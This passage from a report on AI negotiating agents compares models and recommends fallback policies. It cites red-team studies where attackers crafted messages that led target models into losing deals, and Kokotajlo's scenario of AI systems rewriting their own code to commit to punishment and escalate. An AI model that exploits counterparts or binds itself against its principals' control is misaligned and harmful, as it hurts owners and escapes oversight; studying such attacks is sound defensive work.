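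Using a weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5.

The last column understates what a weak seller loses, because it compares payments rather than profits. If the seller of the machine part accepted 14% less than $80, it would receive $68.80, and its profit would fall by more than a third, from $30 to $18.80. The average payments ranged from about $1.2 million to $1.5 million, so they mostly reflect the houses.

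Some buyers also stopped bargaining early when they had no deadline. When the budget was at or above the retail price, models tended to accept the seller's price as soon as they could afford it. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price has to get a discount or leave. Still, giving an agent a generous budget may lead it to stop haggling sooner.

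### Did people notice?

Anthropic tested the same question with real belongings in *Project Deal*, its office marketplace. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The software chose at random which agent acted next, so answering quickly gave no advantage.

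For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Buyers lost about as much from a weak agent as sellers did, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' results. This may be because second-hand goods have no published retail price to limit what a buyer can be talked into paying, though neither study tested that.

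Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results, so participants with the weaker model could not easily have made up for the disadvantage by writing better instructions.

The participants with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

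That comparison can't rule out that people noticed a difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. A weaker agent would also have lost the average participant only about $14 on prices over five or six deals, which is easy to overlook next to whether they got a snowboard they wanted. A company that buys thousands of parts might notice by comparing its prices across agents, but only if it uses more than one.

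### Strength often works through patience

Liang and Xu give the best view of how newer models profit from being stronger. They ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models. The strongest group captured 98.9% of the available surplus, before any deduction for delay, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the strongest group never did.

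Almost all of those losses came from two models that don't reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such agreements in 36.2% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model in the same group, made them in only 2.9%. The two non-reasoning models were also the oldest in the study, so age may explain some of the difference. An owner who switches off reasoning to save time should check that the agent can tell a profit from a loss.

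Between two models from the same company, the stronger one also took a larger share. As a seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 against the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 as a seller against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 did this by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds instead of 2.03. In general, the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest, 3.25 compared with 2.75.

This advantage depends on having time to hold out. A seller that announces a final price after one round removes the second and third rounds, where the stronger model might have gained. This is an inference, because Liang and Xu didn't test a deadline. They did reduce the value of a deal with each round, and by that measure delay used up 21% to 34% of the surplus.

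A stronger model does not always get the better deal. When leading models from different companies negotiated, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus as a seller, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. The patience that the researchers assigned to each agent mattered far more than the model's strength. Everything they varied explained only about 15% of the variation in the split, but patience accounted for 90% of that explained share and strength for 8%. An owner may therefore gain more by telling an agent to be patient than by paying for a better model, as long as the offer stays open.

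### What reasoning adds and what it costs

These comparisons put different models against each other, whereas *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with reasoning on and off. Two copies of each model played three games in English, German and Italian. In one, they divided a set of objects that each player valued differently. In another, each player rearranged objects on a grid until the two grids matched, without seeing the other's grid. In the third, they chose what to keep aboard a sinking balloon. The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined how often the players followed the rules with how good their result was.

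| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 almost four times as expensive to run. GPT-5 mini got nearly the same benefit at a much lower cost, so good results in these games did not require the most expensive model. Llama 70B did worse with reasoning, possibly because its reasoning version was a copy of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own model, R1.

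More text did not always mean more progress. Loops, in which a model repeated the same thought or action at least three times, appeared in 0.2% of Claude 4's reasoning records and 60.3% of Qwen-3's. Qwen-3 still scored well but wrote almost four times as much as most other models. Those loops cost only money in a game without a clock, but in a timed negotiation they could use up the time a model has to answer.

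Each model played against itself, so the scores measure how well two copies did together, not whether a reasoning agent would take more from an opponent that doesn't reason. When Liang and Xu varied reasoning effort between copies of GPT-5.2, higher effort led to agreement in fewer rounds, which raised the value of the deals after the deduction for delay, but the buyer's share stayed about the same.

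An agent that needs fewer rounds can still take more time. An agent that thinks for 5 seconds per round and needs four rounds finishes in 20 seconds, while one that thinks for 30 seconds per round and needs three rounds takes 90. Liang and Xu count delay in rounds, so the second agent is faster by their measure, but only the first would meet a seller's one-minute deadline.

### When a quick, weak agent does better

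*Choose Your Agent* used Gemini 2.5 Flash because the slightly better Gemini 2.5 Pro was too slow for 60-second turns. Even Flash took up 18% of each turn. The paper suggests that this delay pushed hurried players into making their own moves instead of using the agent's advice. Players who let the agent act for them didn't need time to review its answer.

The study compared the two models only in simulations. Its human players never used Pro, the slower model, so it doesn't measure how much they would have lost by using it. No study in this section has put a strong, slow negotiator against a weak, quick one under a shared deadline. In the tests described earlier, models completed fewer timed tasks at higher reasoning effort, which makes it likely that the weaker agent could win, but those tasks weren't negotiations.

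The machine-part example shows when the order would reverse. Suppose a quick model takes 10 seconds and catches half of the bad parts, while a strong one takes 60 seconds and catches them all. As before, 70% of parts are good, and waiting costs nothing. If no check finishes in time, a simple program accepts the offer. The table shows the buyer's expected gain.

| Buyer's agent | Offer lasts 5 seconds | Offer lasts 30 seconds | Offer lasts 90 seconds |
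|---|---|---|---|
| Quick model | $2 | $8 | $8 |
| Strong model | $2 | $2 | $14 |
| Both, running side by side | $2 | $8 | $14 |

The strong model earns $6 more than the other model when it has time to finish the check, and $6 less when it has time for only part of it. If half of all offers last 30 seconds and half last 90, both models average $8. Without the simple program, the strong model would miss the 30-second offers and average $7.

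A seller can face the same choice. Suppose one seller uses a weak model that always replies first but lets the price of the part fall by 14%, the largest loss in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Its rival uses a strong model that holds the price at $80 but replies third. If the buyer behaves like GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the quick seller's expected profit is 0.6 × $18.80 = $11.28 and the strong seller's is about $4. If the buyer waits for all three proposals and is equally likely to choose any of them, the quick seller expects $6.27 and the strong one $10. These figures combine results from unrelated experiments, so they only illustrate that speed is worth more than skill to a seller mainly when the buyer is in a hurry.

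A richer party can run a quick model and a strong one at the same time and use the best answer available when the offer expires. With the even mix of 30-second and 90-second offers, a buyer that does this averages $11, which is $3 more than with either model alone. The fast and slow pairings described earlier showed a similar benefit in games and event streams, but no one seems to have tested them in a market.

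Whether the second model is worth paying for depends on the size of the purchase. If it costs 50 cents to run, it easily pays for itself on an $80 part. On an $8 part, with everything else scaled down to match, the gain would be only 30 cents. A small business could afford both models for an important contract but not for small, routine purchases, while a large company that pays less for computing could use them on nearly everything.

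More computing power can't remove every delay. In the table, running both models doesn't help with a five-second offer because neither can finish in time. Extra computing power also doesn't make a supplier's website load faster or get quicker approval from a principal who is in a meeting.

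## Refusing by default and other policies for the agent

An agent that can't finish its checks before a deadline can follow a fallback plan, most of which its principal can settle in advance. Before contacting a seller, the agent works out the worst terms it should accept, and it accepts a hurried offer only if the offer is clearly better than those terms. Otherwise it asks for more time, then for a hold it can cancel, then for its principal's decision. If it gets none of these before the deadline, it refuses.

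### Setting the limit in advance

The limit is the agent's reservation value, which depends on its outside option. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models negotiate, adds that an agent that would do equally well with or without a deal may prefer to walk away, because a deal brings risk and effort.

For the machine part, the agent needs two price limits. If it has no alternative, these are $100 for a part that has passed the check and $82 for an unchecked part. If another seller's offer would give it a surplus of $5, the limits fall to $95 and $77, and the agent can reject an unchecked part at $80 without further reasoning.

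The second limit should reflect the quality of hurried offers alone. In the earlier case where sellers with bad parts always hurried the buyer, only 54% of hurried parts were good, so an unchecked one was worth about $72.

Working this out beforehand uses none of the time the seller allows, and the seller hasn't yet had a chance to influence the answer. The false rules described earlier worked by changing what the target thought would happen if it refused. An agent that already knows its outside option can compare such a claim with it. The limit can still go out of date, for example when a rival's quote lapses, but the agent should change it only on information from sources the seller doesn't control.

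### Keeping the agent to its limit

Telling a model its limit doesn't guarantee that the model will respect it. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study often accepted losing contracts, although their instructions forbade it. In 109 of 138 such errors, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods, and in the other 29, a seller accepted less than its costs. The agents often sounded confident while making these mistakes. Liang and Xu recommend a separate program that calculates the profit before a contract becomes final, at least for weaker models.

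Stronger models may also need to refuse by default when the other side is trying to exploit them. In Liang and Xu's study, GPT-5.2 never accepted a losing contract when it negotiated with a copy of itself. But in *Profit is the Red Team*, it accepted many losing splits from an opponent that had searched for messages that worked on it.

A program can enforce the limit by inspecting the agent's messages before they are sent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested a layer that checks messages against the rules of a negotiation before the other agent receives them, with 30 trials per condition for each of two models. Agents that bargained in free conversation reached agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with the other. A fixed format for offers raised both figures to 100%, and adding the checks made the outcomes vary less. These results don't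 show how well the layer would work against a deceptive opponent, but the opponent's story doesn't affect a check that compares a price with a stored number.

An easier defence is to give the model written warnings. After finding attacks that worked, Wang and colleagues selected the games in which each target had done worst, asked the target model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the start of its instructions. They ran the same attacker against it again. The table shows the target's average surplus in the game where two agents split 100 points and each has costs of 30.

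| Target model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Every target went from a loss to a gain, but none got close to the 20 points that an even split would have given it. An average of 7 could mean that the target still gave in to pressure and accepted 37 points every time, or that it had learned to refuse, taking an even split in about a third of the games and turning down the offer in the rest.

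The attacks used to develop the rules are also an easy test of them. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the protected targets did well in most settings against attackers that had searched again for new weaknesses. In a minority of cases, the targets needed further rounds of attack and correction. The study gives no figures for these repeat tests.

A program that blocked any split below 30 points would have prevented every loss in the game, whatever the attacker wrote. But it would still have let the target accept 31, so it does not replace the warnings.

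### Which hurried offers to accept

The earlier calculation for a doubtful claim of urgency also gives the value of refusing. When the seller asks $80, allows ten seconds and 70% of the parts are good, accepting unchecked gains the buyer $2 on average. Refusing and asking for a minute gains $14 on average if the seller relents and nothing if the deadline is real. If a share *r* of deadlines are real, refusing is worth 14(1 − *r*) dollars, which is more than accepting gains when fewer than six in seven deadlines are real.

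The better the goods usually are, the more the agent loses by refusing.

| Chance of a good part | Accept unchecked | Refuse, and the seller relents | Refusal pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −$4 | $12 | Always |
| 0.7 | $2 | $14 | Fewer than 86% of deadlines are real |
| 0.8 | $8 | $16 | Fewer than 50% are real |
| 0.9 | $14 | $18 | Fewer than 22% are real |

The same comparison shows how far below the limit a price must be for the agent to accept it under a deadline. At a price of *P*, accepting a part unchecked is worth 82 − *P*, and refusing is worth 0.7(1 − *r*)(100 − *P*), where *r* is the share of deadlines that are real. If three in four deadlines are real, the agent should accept at once at any price up to about $78. If only one in four is real, it should accept at once only up to about $62.

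Nobody seems to have measured how often sellers keep to the deadlines they give software agents. An owner could estimate this from the agent's records by counting how often expired offers come back. But an agent that always accepts never sees what happens after a deadline, so refusing some offers can help it learn whether a seller keeps to its deadlines. This is especially useful with sellers it will deal with again.

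### Asking for time, a hold or a decision

The agent should ask for more time before the offer expires, since it can still accept if the seller says no. But a seller that expects the agent to accept after a "no" will always say no. If the seller is bluffing about the deadline, the request will get more time only if the agent is prepared to refuse the offer.

An agent that asks for more time by saying "I need 60 seconds" reveals how long its check takes, and the seller can respond with 59 seconds, just too little for the full check. Asking every seller for the same generous period reveals less.

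If the seller won't extend the offer, it may agree to a reversible hold, which reserves the part while leaving the agent free to walk away. The agent gains $12 from a hold compared with accepting unchecked. The seller would earn $30 from an unchecked sale and $21 from a checked one, so it loses $9 plus the cost of keeping the part aside. If that cost is under $3, the agent can pay the seller a fee that leaves both better off.

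The fee depends on what the agent would do without the hold. If the seller knows that the agent would refuse, it is choosing between the $21 and nothing, so it should grant the hold for free as long as keeping the part aside costs less than $21.

A right to cancel after buying has much the same effect. If returning a bad part costs the buyer $10, buying now and checking later is worth 14 − 0.3 × 10 = $11. A safe hold expires without a purchase if the agent does nothing. An agent should be more careful with a hold that becomes a purchase unless the agent cancels in time, because language models can lose track of time and the buyer pays when they do.

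Next, the agent should ask its principal, if there is any chance of an answer. A useful request includes the price, the limit, the facts the agent couldn't check, the expiry time and a note that the agent will refuse if it gets no reply. But asking with 30 seconds left may only pass the pressure on to the principal, who may approve without reading. For routine purchases, the owner may do better to set a generous limit in advance and let the agent refuse everything above it.

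If all of this fails, the agent refuses. The owner has to make this an explicit rule because Shimizu and colleagues found that models often buy even after noticing a problem.

### A rule that the seller can see

So far, the seller's deadline has stayed the same whatever the agent does, but a seller that knows the agent's rule will choose its deadline based on it. The table uses the $80 part with a 70% chance of being good.

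| Agent's rule for hurried offers | Seller earns from a short deadline | Seller earns from an open offer | Seller's choice | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | $30 | $21 | Short deadline | $2 |
| Refuse | $0 | $21 | Open offer | $14 |

Default refusal is therefore worth $12 to a buyer whose seller knows about it, and the buyer never has to refuse anything. But if a short deadline arrives anyway, the agent gains $2 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A seller that expects the agent to compare these payoffs and accept will still set the short deadline. The rule protects the buyer only if the seller believes the agent will refuse even when accepting looks better.

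In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained why a negotiator can gain by giving up choices. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Saying "I won't pay more than $16,000" achieves nothing, because the seller expects the buyer to give way. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now cost the buyer $24,000 in all. If the seller knows about the bet and the buyer can't cancel it, the seller can get $16,000 or nothing.

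Representatives can commit to a fixed rule more easily than the people they represent. Schelling describes a messenger who carries an offer with a time limit and is too far from home to get new instructions before it expires. The other side gains nothing by arguing with the messenger. An AI agent with a fixed rule is in the same position when its principal is in a meeting, so the slow approval that earlier looked like a weakness helps the agent once the seller knows about it.

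An owner could publish the rule or have the agent state it in its first message. Telling sellers that the agent never accepts an offer it can't check protects the buyer. The rule should cover only time, though, because sellers who knew the agent's highest price could charge that much.

Schelling also identified ways for the other side to undo a commitment. The seller of the house could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A seller facing a software agent could write to the principal, who might override the rule, so the commitment holds only if the principal also refuses. The seller could also argue that the rule doesn't apply, perhaps by calling a deadline a technical timeout. A language model that interprets its own rule might accept such arguments, which is another reason to enforce the rule with ordinary software.

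An agent's apparent patience can also work as a commitment, though the best setting varies. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, both sides knew how much each agent supposedly lost by waiting, but an owner could give its agent a false figure. When delay caused moderate losses, seven of the nine models did better as sellers when told to be more patient than their owners really were. When delay caused small losses, five of the nine did better as buyers when told to be *less* patient. Telling an agent to be patient is therefore not always safe, and an owner should test the instruction on the model it plans to use.

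### When the deadline is real

Some sellers can't extend a deadline to suit a buyer's rule, because goods such as fresh fish spoil. If every deadline is real, refusing by default costs the buyer $2 per hurried offer when 70% of parts are good, and $14 when 90% are.

Accepting clear bargains removes part of this cost. A seller that really needs a quick answer can afford a discount, and in the earlier example the discounted price was $68. By the calculation above, the agent should take that offer immediately if more than about 38% of deadlines are real. The agent can also check suppliers and products in advance for things it buys regularly, which leaves less to check when an offer with a short deadline arrives.

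The agent also doesn't have to refuse every time. The seller earns $21 from an open offer and $30 whenever the agent accepts a hurried one, so it prefers the open offer as long as the agent accepts hurried ones less than 70% of the time. When 90% of parts are good, the agent could randomly accept almost nine in ten hurried offers without making the short deadline profitable. It would then keep most of the $14, on average, when a deadline is real. But a seller can't confirm a random rule from one refusal or one acceptance, so this policy is harder to make credible than always refusing.

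The objection is strongest when the buyer needs the goods badly. Suppose going without a part costs the buyer $10 because its machine stands idle. Accepting unchecked still gains $2. Checking now gains $11, because the buyer ends up without a part three times in ten, and refusing when the deadline is real loses $10. Refusing therefore pays only if fewer than three in seven deadlines are real, down from six in seven. An owner should relax the rule for urgent needs and not disclose the urgency.

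### When the seller can't see the rule

A seller that deals with thousands of anonymous agents won't know which ones refuse hurried offers. As shown earlier, a short deadline earns the seller more than an open offer if the share of buyers who accept without checking is larger than the share of good parts. If 70% of the parts are good, the seller therefore prefers an open offer only if more than 30% of buyers refuse hurried offers.

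Below that share, a buyer that refuses loses the offer without changing how sellers behave. Above it, sellers leave their offers open for everyone, including buyers that would have accepted without checking. So each owner would prefer that other people's agents do the refusing. One company could solve this by making refusal the default in a widely used agent, since its customers alone might make up 30% of the market.

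Refusing by default also works better when the agent deals with the same seller repeatedly. Refusing costs the agent $2 when the deadline is real, and persuading the seller to leave a later offer open gains it $12, so one open offer makes up for six refusals. If the seller can recognise the agent, the agent doesn't need to announce its rule, because the seller can learn it by trying short deadlines and seeing them fail.

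### When a rival wants the deal to fail

A rival that wants the same part could exploit default refusal by slowing the agent's checks until the offer expires. An agent that accepted when time ran out would at least get the $2, or $14 when 90% of parts are good.

Here, though, the seller isn't the attacker. It earns $21 by waiting for the buyer to finish, so it has good reason to grant an extension unless the rival has already offered to buy. An agent whose check is running much longer than usual should therefore ask for one early, while the seller can still respond.

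Whatever the agent does by default when time runs out, someone may profit from triggering it. A seller can exploit an agent that accepts, and a rival can exploit one that refuses. For most purchases, the seller seems the more likely attacker, since it sets the deadline and writes the page the agent has to read. In an auction or a market with few goods, rivals may be the bigger threat to the agent's owner.

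### When doing nothing is costly

Refusing a bad offer normally returns the agent to its outside option, but a threat makes that option worse. Suppose a supplier demands an extra $50 by noon and otherwise threatens to spend $20 on a smear campaign that would cost the buyer $100. Ignoring the demand may cost the buyer more than paying.

A seller that says it will sell to someone else isn't making this kind of threat, because it would want to do that anyway. The supplier, by contrast, wants the effect of threatening to spend $20 on hurting the buyer, but doesn't want to spend it.

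If the supplier knows beforehand that the agent never pays, a threat can only lose the supplier money, so it has no reason to make one. But if the supplier has already committed itself, refusing costs the buyer $100. Schelling therefore argued that a party should show that it won't give in before the other side makes the threat. Some trucks in the 1950s carried signs saying "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control", so a robber who read the sign knew that threatening the driver would be useless.

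An owner can limit an agent's authority in the same way. Schelling gives the example of trade negotiators who may discuss only cheese and cars. They can't respond to a threat about some other tariff, so the other side has less reason to make it. An agent authorised only to agree on the price and delivery of a part would likewise have no authority to pay to stop a smear campaign. If a supplier ignores this limit or never learns of it, the buyer may still suffer the full $100 loss.

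### The danger of committing first

If committing first is valuable, both sides will want to do it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could lead agents to bind themselves before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that judge each action only by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters more. Whoever commits first can therefore control the other. An agent that thinks longer would make a better commitment, but it might meanwhile learn that the other side has already committed.

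The race to commit first creates time pressure without anybody setting a deadline. An agent loses its chance to go first when it learns of the other side's commitment, no matter when that happens, so it may gain by not finding out. Schelling noticed in 1956 that a message can't deter a negotiator who is known to be out of reach.

The worst outcome is that both sides commit without knowing that the other has. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by post and sign binding final offers before their letters cross. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a version for AI systems. Two systems each create a successor that must demand 60% of something, and neither can verify what the other has done until both demands, which add up to 120%, are locked in.

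Kokotajlo describes a more extreme case, in which two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them but define bullying slightly differently. When they eventually meet, they fight an all-out war that neither wanted.

One objection is that a capable system would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early discourages the thinking that would reveal the better choice. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He replies that software can bind itself more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and may have less reputation to lose. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is serious.

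Attempts to dismiss the commitment race problem haven't settled it either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, first argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and then argued only that a small clash between commitments need not escalate into disaster.

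For a purchasing agent, the same clash is much milder. The buyer's software refuses anything it can't check in a minute, and the seller's software withdraws every offer after ten seconds, so they never trade and together lose the $35 an open offer would have produced. Default refusal is a fairly safe commitment because the worst it can do is lose a purchase. A promise to punish hurried offers, for example by blacklisting the seller forever, would be riskier, since a mistaken punishment could cost far more than the part. Commitments that take effect only after a waiting period would let both sides notice a clash, but they might then compete over who withdraws.

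### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is meant to reduce the harm a threat does when the agent doesn't give in, rather than to prevent the threat. The owner gives the agent an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, so that others can threaten that goal instead.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates this with a competitor that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless a business leaves the local market. The owner tells the business's agent to care just as much about the competitor burning $100 of its own money. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat should be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the competitor burns the money, the business is unharmed.

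The owner doesn't have to judge how strong its bargaining position is, and the competitor loses nothing. However, the competitor must believe that the agent treats both threats alike, and even then it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The owner could give it one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat, but that would change how the agent treats competitors who don't know about the arrangement.

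The researchers tested whether language models could behave this way. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and sampled 20 responses per scenario from each model. A successful method would make the model give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

Just explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) matched the original behaviour best, and a three-step method came close. In three separate requests, the model checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version. The last request doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't reason that the money doesn't matter.

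The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. These side effects matter because an agent that rushed to save burning money in ordinary situations would be a nuisance to its owner.

The study used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and each could only give in or refuse. Their ordinary reactions to threats were also erratic. In early trials, some seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to adjust the instructions before they could test the method. An owner would need to fix that weakness before adding a surrogate goal, since an agent that gives in to pointless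 threats can already be exploited without one.

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A hasty commitment could therefore rule them out. A safety rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to ask.

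A surrogate goal also gives the agent no extra time to decide. The three-step method slows the agent down because it needs three model responses instead of the usual one. If an agent already struggles with a ten-second deadline, its owner would have to choose either fine-tuning, which has larger side effects, or a fixed refusal that requires no reasoning.

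## Market rules and laws that limit time pressure

Default refusal works only if the owner sets up the rule, the agent follows it, and the seller believes the agent will. Marketplaces and laws can protect agents that have no such rule by requiring sellers to give buyers time to decide, letting buyers withdraw a hasty acceptance, or removing the reward for being first.

### Taking back an early yes

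Economists have studied such rules mainly in job markets. Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, simulated a job market in the laboratory with five firms, whose quality ranged from 1 to 5, and six applicants, whose quality ranged from 1 to 6, with higher numbers being better. Each firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned the product of their qualities. The best firm and the best applicant would earn 30 points each if they matched, and anyone left unmatched earned nothing.

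A firm that hired early had to guess how good an applicant was. Each market lasted nine periods, and information about the applicants arrived in periods 1, 4 and 7. Only the last instalment settled their ranks. Participants played 20 markets in a row under one of three sets of rules:

- Firms could make exploding offers, which lapsed within the period, and acceptances were binding.
- Firms could make only open offers, which an applicant could hold until the end.
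- Firms could make exploding offers, but an applicant who had accepted one could switch to a better offer for a fee of one point.

The first few markets looked much the same under all three. The table shows the last five, when participants had experience.

| Rules | Markets with a lasting match before the ranks were known | Total earnings, as a share of the maximum | Firm–applicant pairs that would both have preferred each other |
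|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers, binding acceptances | 100% | 93% | About 3 |
| Open offers only | 23% | 96% | About 1 |
| Exploding offers, revocable acceptances | 40% | 98% | About 1 |

The earnings look close together because even random matching would have produced 75% of the maximum. Binding exploding offers captured 72% of the possible improvement over random matching, open offers 84% and revocable acceptances 92%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and the 98% figure for revocable acceptances excludes one session in which a participant refused every offer.

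Most firms kept making exploding offers even when applicants could back out after accepting. The deadlines did less harm because applicants could accept an offer and keep looking.

Niederle and Roth explain how a few hasty applicants can push a whole market toward early hiring. If some applicants accept early, good firms that wait will lose them, so those firms start making early offers too. The best jobs then go early, so it becomes rational for patient applicants to accept early as well. Under the other two sets of rules, an applicant who is afraid to turn down an offer can hold it, or accept it and switch later, so firms gain little by hurrying anyone. The rules work even for people who would never refuse an offer, which makes them relevant to agents that tend to take the first proposal.

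Compared with open offers, binding exploding offers reduced the best firm's earnings by 16% and raised the second-worst firm's by 45%. Sellers with mediocre goods may likewise gain most from hurrying buyers, which would give them reason to resist rules that limit time pressure.

In the experiment the employers lacked information, while in the machine-part example the buyer lacks it. Wages were also fixed, so a firm couldn't charge applicants for keeping an offer open.

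### The April 15 Resolution

American graduate schools have used both remedies for decades. Under the Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2026), students don't have to answer an offer of financial support for the coming autumn before April 15, and those who accept earlier can still withdraw. The Council encourages students who withdraw to tell the programme promptly, but doesn't require them to formally decline before April 15. After that date, they must withdraw in writing.

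The Council has strengthened the student's position. Since autumn 2020, students no longer need a formal release from the programme whose offer they accepted, according to the University of Utah's *April 15 Resolution* page. Every offer the Resolution covers should also include a copy of it or a link to it, so that a student under pressure can check the rule. An agent marketplace could similarly attach its minimum response time to each offer in a form that software can read.

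The Resolution binds only universities that sign it, and it doesn't cover offers of admission. The Council approved the current wording on April 10, 2026, and universities that signed an earlier version must sign again, according to its notice, *Sign Onto the April 15 Resolution*. Niederle and Roth, writing when more than 350 universities had signed, credit the policy with helping to keep the market orderly for many years.

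They also explain why it suits graduate schools. A programme that admits many students can make many offers at once and cope if a few more or fewer accept. A hospital with three training posts can't risk four acceptances, so it has to wait for one answer before making the next offer. Hospitals tried keeping offers open but ran out of time to fill their posts, and eventually moved to a central *match*, in which applicants and hospitals rank each other and a clearing house pairs them.

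The same difference exists between goods. A software company can leave a thousand offers open because it can't run out of licences. If a dealer with one used lathe must give each of five interested buyers a minute to decide, the sale may take five minutes, and a buyer further down the list may leave before their turn.

Letting people withdraw from offers they accepted early can also protect a central market from deals made outside it. American gastroenterologists restarted their match in 2006, after years of exploding offers made almost two years before the job began. Many programme directors wanted to wait but feared that competitors would hire the best candidates first. The professional organisations therefore let applicants resign from a post they had accepted early and enter the match. In the first year, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part and filled 98% of the posts they offered.

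Federal judges agreed not to hire law clerks before a set date, but candidates still almost never went back on a promise to a judge. In a survey of students, the most common experience was to accept an offer on the first permitted day. A rule about when offers may start doesn't give candidates time to compare them.

### Why tiny differences in speed pay

Most financial exchanges have an extreme version of first-proposal bias built into their rules, because they trade continuously and process requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this design rewards speed even when all traders have the same information.

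Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at $10.00, and public news then raises its value to $10.05. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while nine other firms try to buy. All ten see the news at the same moment and have equally fast computers, but the exchange must process one request first. Nine times out of ten that request will be a purchase, and the dealer will sell a share worth $10.05 for $10.00, so its average loss is 4.5 cents.

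The dealer covers such losses by charging everyone a little more to trade. A firm that becomes slightly faster than the rest wins the whole 5 cents every time, so each firm has a reason to spend money on speed. Once all of them have done so, they have spent the money without gaining an advantage over one another.

Cramton and colleagues propose *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at one price that balances supply and demand. The dealer in the example would normally have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards $10.05 and leave the winner with almost no profit. A firm that is ten microseconds faster would have an advantage only when the news arrived in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which would happen one time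 in 10,000.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured what these races cost. It used nine weeks of complete message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015, including every attempt to buy or cancel that came too late. Ordinary market data leave out these failed requests, so they don't show who lost each race.

Trading firms raced over a typical large company's shares 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in the largest 100 companies.

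Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races work like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that removing the races would cut investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by about 17%, but they did not observe an exchange switching to batch auctions. Extrapolating from one exchange, they estimate that the sums at stake in share markets worldwide come to roughly $5 billion a year.

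### Collecting proposals before showing them

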